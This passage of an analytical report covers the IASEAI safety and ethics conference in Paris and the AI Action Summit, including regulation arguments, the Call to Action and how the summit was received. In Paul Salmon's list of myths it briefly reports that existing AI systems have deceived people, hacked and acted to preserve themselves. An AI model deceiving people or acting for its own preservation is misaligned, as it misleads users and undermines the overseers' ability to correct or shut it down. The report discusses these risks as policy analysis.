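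AEHRC calls these the first guidelines of their kind but doesn't list what they require. Two other documents show what such guidance can contain. *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, a 2019 article, tells developers to keep a qualified professional as the final decision-maker and asks hospitals to train staff not to rely too much on the software. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) is for clinicians rather than developers, and warns that evidence of safety and efficacy may lag behind the adoption of AI.

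The word "first" seems too strong given the 2019 article, unless AEHRC means the first guidelines that developers and clinicians produced together. Involving clinicians was sensible because they can say when a warning would interrupt an examination or when they would be tempted to accept a recommendation without checking it. But AEHRC doesn't mention patients, who bear the consequences of a mistake and may weigh privacy or speed differently from their doctors.

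Keeping a person in charge is also difficult. Rishab Jain of Google DeepMind discussed experiments in which people and AI systems shared oversight. Working together improved judgement, SCTY reports, but people risked relying too heavily on the AI. For example, requiring a doctor to make the final decision offers little protection if the doctor nearly always agrees with the software.

According to Forrester, Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon University proposed combining several measures of fairness and ranking them by importance, an approach based on the ideas of the political philosopher John Rawls. A ranking is useful because the measures can conflict. For example, a hospital that adjusts its triage model to equalise the rate of missed emergencies between two groups may create a difference in the rate of false alarms, so it has to know which matters more. Forrester found that participants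 disagreed about how to measure bias, and that some were convinced nobody can remove it.

### Safety engineering and AI agents

Benjamin Hilton of the UK's AI Safety Institute presented safety cases, a method that AI researchers have borrowed from high-risk industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim that its model won't help anyone build a weapon. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the safeguards block harmful requests and that users can't remove them, and back each one with test results. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step instead of debating whether the model is safe in general. But a safety case can't make up for weak tests, and it falls short of the guarantee that IASEAI wants.

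Aviation already takes a similar approach. The GW Trustworthy AI Initiative reports in *GW TAI Professor Peng Wei Shapes Global AI Safety Conversation* (2025) that Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer at George Washington University, spoke about AI safety and certification in aircraft. He called for rigorous validation at a different Paris conference that month. Alan Winfield and Pericle Salvini presented work on accident investigation, which aviation also depends on because engineers can correct a design only if somebody establishes why it failed.

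Zhijing Jin's talk has the clearest experimental result in the written accounts. She presented GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents draw on a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. Most of the agents failed to cooperate sustainably, which SCTY attributes to weak long-term reasoning. Ethical strategies improved the outcome. If poor reasoning was the main cause, more capable models should do better without special training in ethics, but greater capability might not help if the agents could foresee the collapse and took too much anyway. SCTY gives no figures for the size of either effect.

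Chandler Smith of Cooperative AI argued that existing benchmarks miss the failures that arise when many agents interact. This is also a reason to be cautious about GovSim, because agents that share well in a simulation may behave differently with strangers or with people. Margaret Mitchell took the strongest position, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Interpretability had its own track, but there is less of a written record of it. Forrester described a hopeful mood about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the individual computations inside a model, but expected explanations of large language models only "eventually". It advised companies to keep their AI systems traceable and observable in the meantime. This can help them find out what a system did even when they can't explain why.

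## What the conference asked of governments, and how it was received

Companies can build and sell AI systems without using any of the methods researchers presented in Paris, so several speakers asked what governments should require. IASEAI included some of their answers in its Call to Action, a ten-point statement it issued on the final day of the conference, three days before the AI Action Summit opened.

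### The arguments for regulation

Stuart Russell opened the conference by describing two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and one with no AI at all. He then said that "we are currently pursuing a third option". As Forrester recounts, he compared humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that has to stay in the air forever, though nobody has set safety standards it must meet before take-off. He argued that everybody will be on board, since people who never use AI will still live with its effects, and that a serious failure would be permanent, since the plane can't land for repairs. He concluded that the world shouldn't build such AI systems until it knows how to control them.

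The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Aviation standards came out of decades of crashes and investigations, and the Wright brothers could not have written them. If AI spreads in stages and companies can withdraw faulty models, regulators can learn in the same way. The analogy fits only a system that people can no longer switch off, so its strength depends on how close such systems are. Russell also exaggerated slightly about standards. The first bans in the European Union's AI Act, on uses such as social scoring, had taken effect four days earlier, although they did little to prevent loss of control.

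Max Tegmark complained that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters has to meet more safety standards than AI does, according to *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Alistair Knott, a computer scientist who attended. Tegmark wanted inspectors to examine the most advanced models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. But inspectors would have to guess which failures to look for in a general-purpose model, because it has no fixed list of uses, whereas a drug is tested for a stated purpose. The comparison works better for what Tegmark called "tool AI", systems built for particular jobs such as healthcare. He thought these could provide the benefits people want without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

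He also argued that the United States and China should restrict AGI purely out of self-interest. His reasoning was that if neither country could control AGI, winning the race to build it would be worthless, and both would be better off if nobody raced. This argument works only if both governments believe they couldn't control AGI. A government that expects to control it still has a reason to race, and its rival then has a reason to follow.

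Joseph Stiglitz approached regulation as an economist. The "invisible hand" is Adam Smith's image for the way people who pursue their own interests in a market can end up serving the public. Stiglitz said that the hand often seems invisible because "it's not there". His argument, as SCTY and Knott report it, goes roughly like this:

1. In many circumstances, the pursuit of self-interest doesn't make society better off.
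2. AI companies' interests differ from society's, as happens in the American healthcare system.
3. A company with such interests will probably build AI that serves the company.
4. Markets alone therefore won't align AI with the public interest, even if engineers learn to make a system do exactly what its owner wants.

Stiglitz expected AI to increase inequality, especially between countries, and thought one company would probably dominate if the technology advanced quickly. He also worried about information, which he called a public good. Reading a news report leaves no less of it for others, and people who haven't paid are hard to exclude, so markets tend to produce too little good reporting. He wanted regulation, taxes and intellectual property law to correct this, partly by giving creators a reason to produce reliable work.

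A critic could reply that governments have interests of their own. Stiglitz partly conceded this when he said that regulation would always be imperfect, but Knott also reports him saying that platforms must be "public, not private". Maria Ressa told the same conference that democracies were starting to elect autocrats, and a publicly owned platform would be useful to an autocrat who took office.

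On the final panel, Gillian Hadfield argued that nobody yet knows what limits to place on AI, but that the technology is moving quickly and new legal institutions take time to build. Governments should therefore begin "laying the groundwork [and] the capacity for governments to respond and act", she said, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. A government could, for example, set up a register of large models and hire people who can evaluate them before it decides what to prohibit.

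This is the most modest of these proposals and probably the easiest for a sceptic to accept, because it doesn't commit anybody to a particular limit. But a new agency with no settled task may look for one, and a government can point to the agency as progress while putting off the rules. Preparation alone is also too slow for anyone who shares Russell's view of the urgency.

### The Call to Action

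IASEAI addressed the Call to lawmakers, academics and the public. The Center for AI Policy also counts industry leaders among its intended readers. The complete statement is on the association's website, and summaries of it pick out six demands, some of which may belong to the same point:

| Demand | Who would have to act | What would show that they had |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | Lawmakers, then companies | A company breaks the law if it stays silent |
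| Binding safety standards | Lawmakers | A law with requirements and penalties |
| Global cooperation | Governments | An agreement that creates obligations |
| More publicly funded research | Governments | Higher research budgets |
| Preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society | Everybody addressed | No obvious test |
| Recognising the significance of new developments in AI | Everybody addressed | No obvious test |

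Incident reporting, part of the fifth point, is the most specific request. Winfield, who had lobbied for it, was especially pleased that it was included. The OECD released a common framework for such reports in early 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and countries can use it for mandatory or voluntary schemes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California passed a law with a similar duty in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require companies across the United States to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and other grave events. It also cites an OECD database in which incidents rose by almost half between April and October. The OECD compiles that database from news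 coverage, so it misses incidents that companies keep quiet, which a legal duty to report would help to reveal.

The EU has a binding law, but many other governments have preferred softer instruments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey from November, includes an African Union strategy, two guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and a declaration by Latin American and Caribbean countries. Campaigners are still asking for fairly basic requirements. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* presents one such appeal, made before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

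Countries have held more meetings on AI since the Call without agreeing to binding limits on the most advanced systems. In January, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) argued that the summits are the only forum dedicated to such systems. It proposed one track for a core group of leading countries and experts to discuss them, and another for a wider range of participants to work on AI's public benefits. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Russell was still asking for coordinated international action at a meeting in New Delhi the following month, arguing that the harms cross borders. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race towards superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute. Ministers also called for talks on a treaty covering autonomous weapons.

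How governments responded on research funding depends on what counts as research. At the summit, the European Commission launched a €200 billion investment initiative, including €20 billion for four large facilities to train AI models, and France announced a $400 million endowment for public datasets and open-source tools. This money was mainly for building AI, and governments could spend all of it without learning how to make AI systems safe.

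Winfield was disappointed only that IASEAI had not explicitly mentioned AI's energy use in the Call. In her keynote, Kate Crawford had said that regulators should make companies account fully for their energy sources, their emissions and the life cycles of their products. Her reason was the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases consumption. If each query to a language model uses less energy, people may send so many more that total energy use rises.

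### The summit's declaration

Fifty-eight countries signed the AI Action Summit's declaration. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they emphasised narrowing digital divides, open AI models and progress towards the UN's development goals. They also endorsed AI that is ethical, safe and trustworthy, and warned against market concentration, a concern Stiglitz shares. They went further than IASEAI had on sustainability. On safety, they praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but created no new obligations. Knott points out that they didn't mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

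The Call seems to have had no effect on this text. The newsletter Transformer had obtained a draft the week before, and its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says the final version was identical. Russell called the draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Call was issued on a Friday afternoon and was unlikely to change a document that dozens of governments would adopt the following Tuesday. IASEAI probably had a better chance of influencing what came afterwards.

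The two best-known refusals to sign, by Britain and the United States, had little in common. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security, a complaint that parts of it were too weak. US Vice President JD Vance objected to heavy regulation. He argued that AI is a young industry that could transform the economy, and that excessive rules could kill it "just as it's taking off". He wanted pro-growth policies that would preserve American leadership. He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly protect it from competitors. Stiglitz also feared domination by one company, but saw that as a reason to regulate.

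Others in Paris shared some of Vance's priorities. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the biggest risk was "missing out". President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's co-chair, told the EU to simplify its rules because Europe was too slow for investors. According to Knott, Yann LeCun of Meta called AI regulation "medieval" at a separate conference on AI, science and society.

People can hold this position without thinking that AI is harmless. They may believe that delay would deprive patients of useful medicine, or that a country which slows down alone will hand the technology to a less careful rival. The second worry is also a reason to seek an international agreement, since a rule that bound every major developer would leave none of them behind. On delay, the economist Mariana Mazzucato said in a BBC broadcast from the summit that regulation stimulates innovation, and gave pharmaceuticals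 as her example. Drug regulation does give companies a reason to develop products that work, but it also keeps those products off the market for years during trials.

### What attendees made of it

Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, attended the conference and wrote about it for The Conversation. In the version his university republished, UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, he reports critics' view that the summit sidelined safety in favour of commercial opportunities. He blames governments' and the public's disregard for safety on five beliefs:

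1. **AGI is only science fiction.** Salmon replies that many experts think it is close.
2. **Current AI is nothing to worry about.** It has already contributed to fatal crashes, biased decisions and election interference.
3. **Current AI isn't clever, so it is easy to control.** Existing systems have deceived people, hacked and acted to preserve themselves, and this can cause harm whether or not it counts as intelligence.
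4. **Regulation is enough.** Safety also needs standards, training, incident reporting and much else.
5. **The risk comes from the technology itself.** It comes from the way AI interacts with people, organisations and other machines, so controlling each component separately won't work.

The first three beliefs could well make somebody complacent. The fourth is an odd explanation for a government's disregard of safety, because a person who thinks regulation is sufficient presumably wants some regulation. The fifth is a criticism of how safety researchers work, similar to Chandler Smith's point about benchmarks. Vance could have accepted Salmon's corrections to all five beliefs and still put growth and American leadership first.

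Other assessments of the summit were mostly unfavourable. Transformer complained that the organisers had moved the International AI Safety Report to a side event while featuring executives prominently. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, agreed that the focus had moved away from safety but called the summit a successful fundraiser. Knott reports that speakers at a workshop for national AI safety institutes described the summit as "a wasted opportunity". They had wanted companies to present their safety procedures there so that outsiders could criticise them.

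The Center for AI Policy, which favours regulation, thought that a gathering of people already committed to AI safety was not enough, and that the debate has to include sceptics of government intervention.

The list of keynote speakers partly supports that description of the conference. Of the ten that ICT4Peace names, Hinton, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Tegmark and Anca Dragan spoke about advanced AI and its control. The other five spoke about the media, ethical AI, economic risk, sustainability and global governance, subjects that many safety researchers would consider outside their field. The description is therefore too sweeping if "committed to AI safety" means worried about losing control of AI.

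It is much more accurate about regulation. Winfield noticed a "strong consensus" in favour of it, and none of the published accounts mentions a keynote speaker who opposed it. Industry's presence didn't change this. Among the keynote speakers who worked for technology companies, Crawford wanted more disclosure and Margaret Mitchell opposed fully autonomous agents. Forrester found that businesses that buy AI were "conspicuously absent", although they could demand safer products from their suppliers without waiting for a law.

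IASEAI could have found opponents nearby. LeCun was in Paris, and Knott thought the conference where he spoke had more people from the anti-regulation camp. The Center for AI Policy suggested compromises to discuss with them, such as strict requirements for high-risk uses and few for the rest, or rules that change as the technology does. Both would still need someone to decide which uses are high-risk, and Vance and Russell would probably disagree about that.
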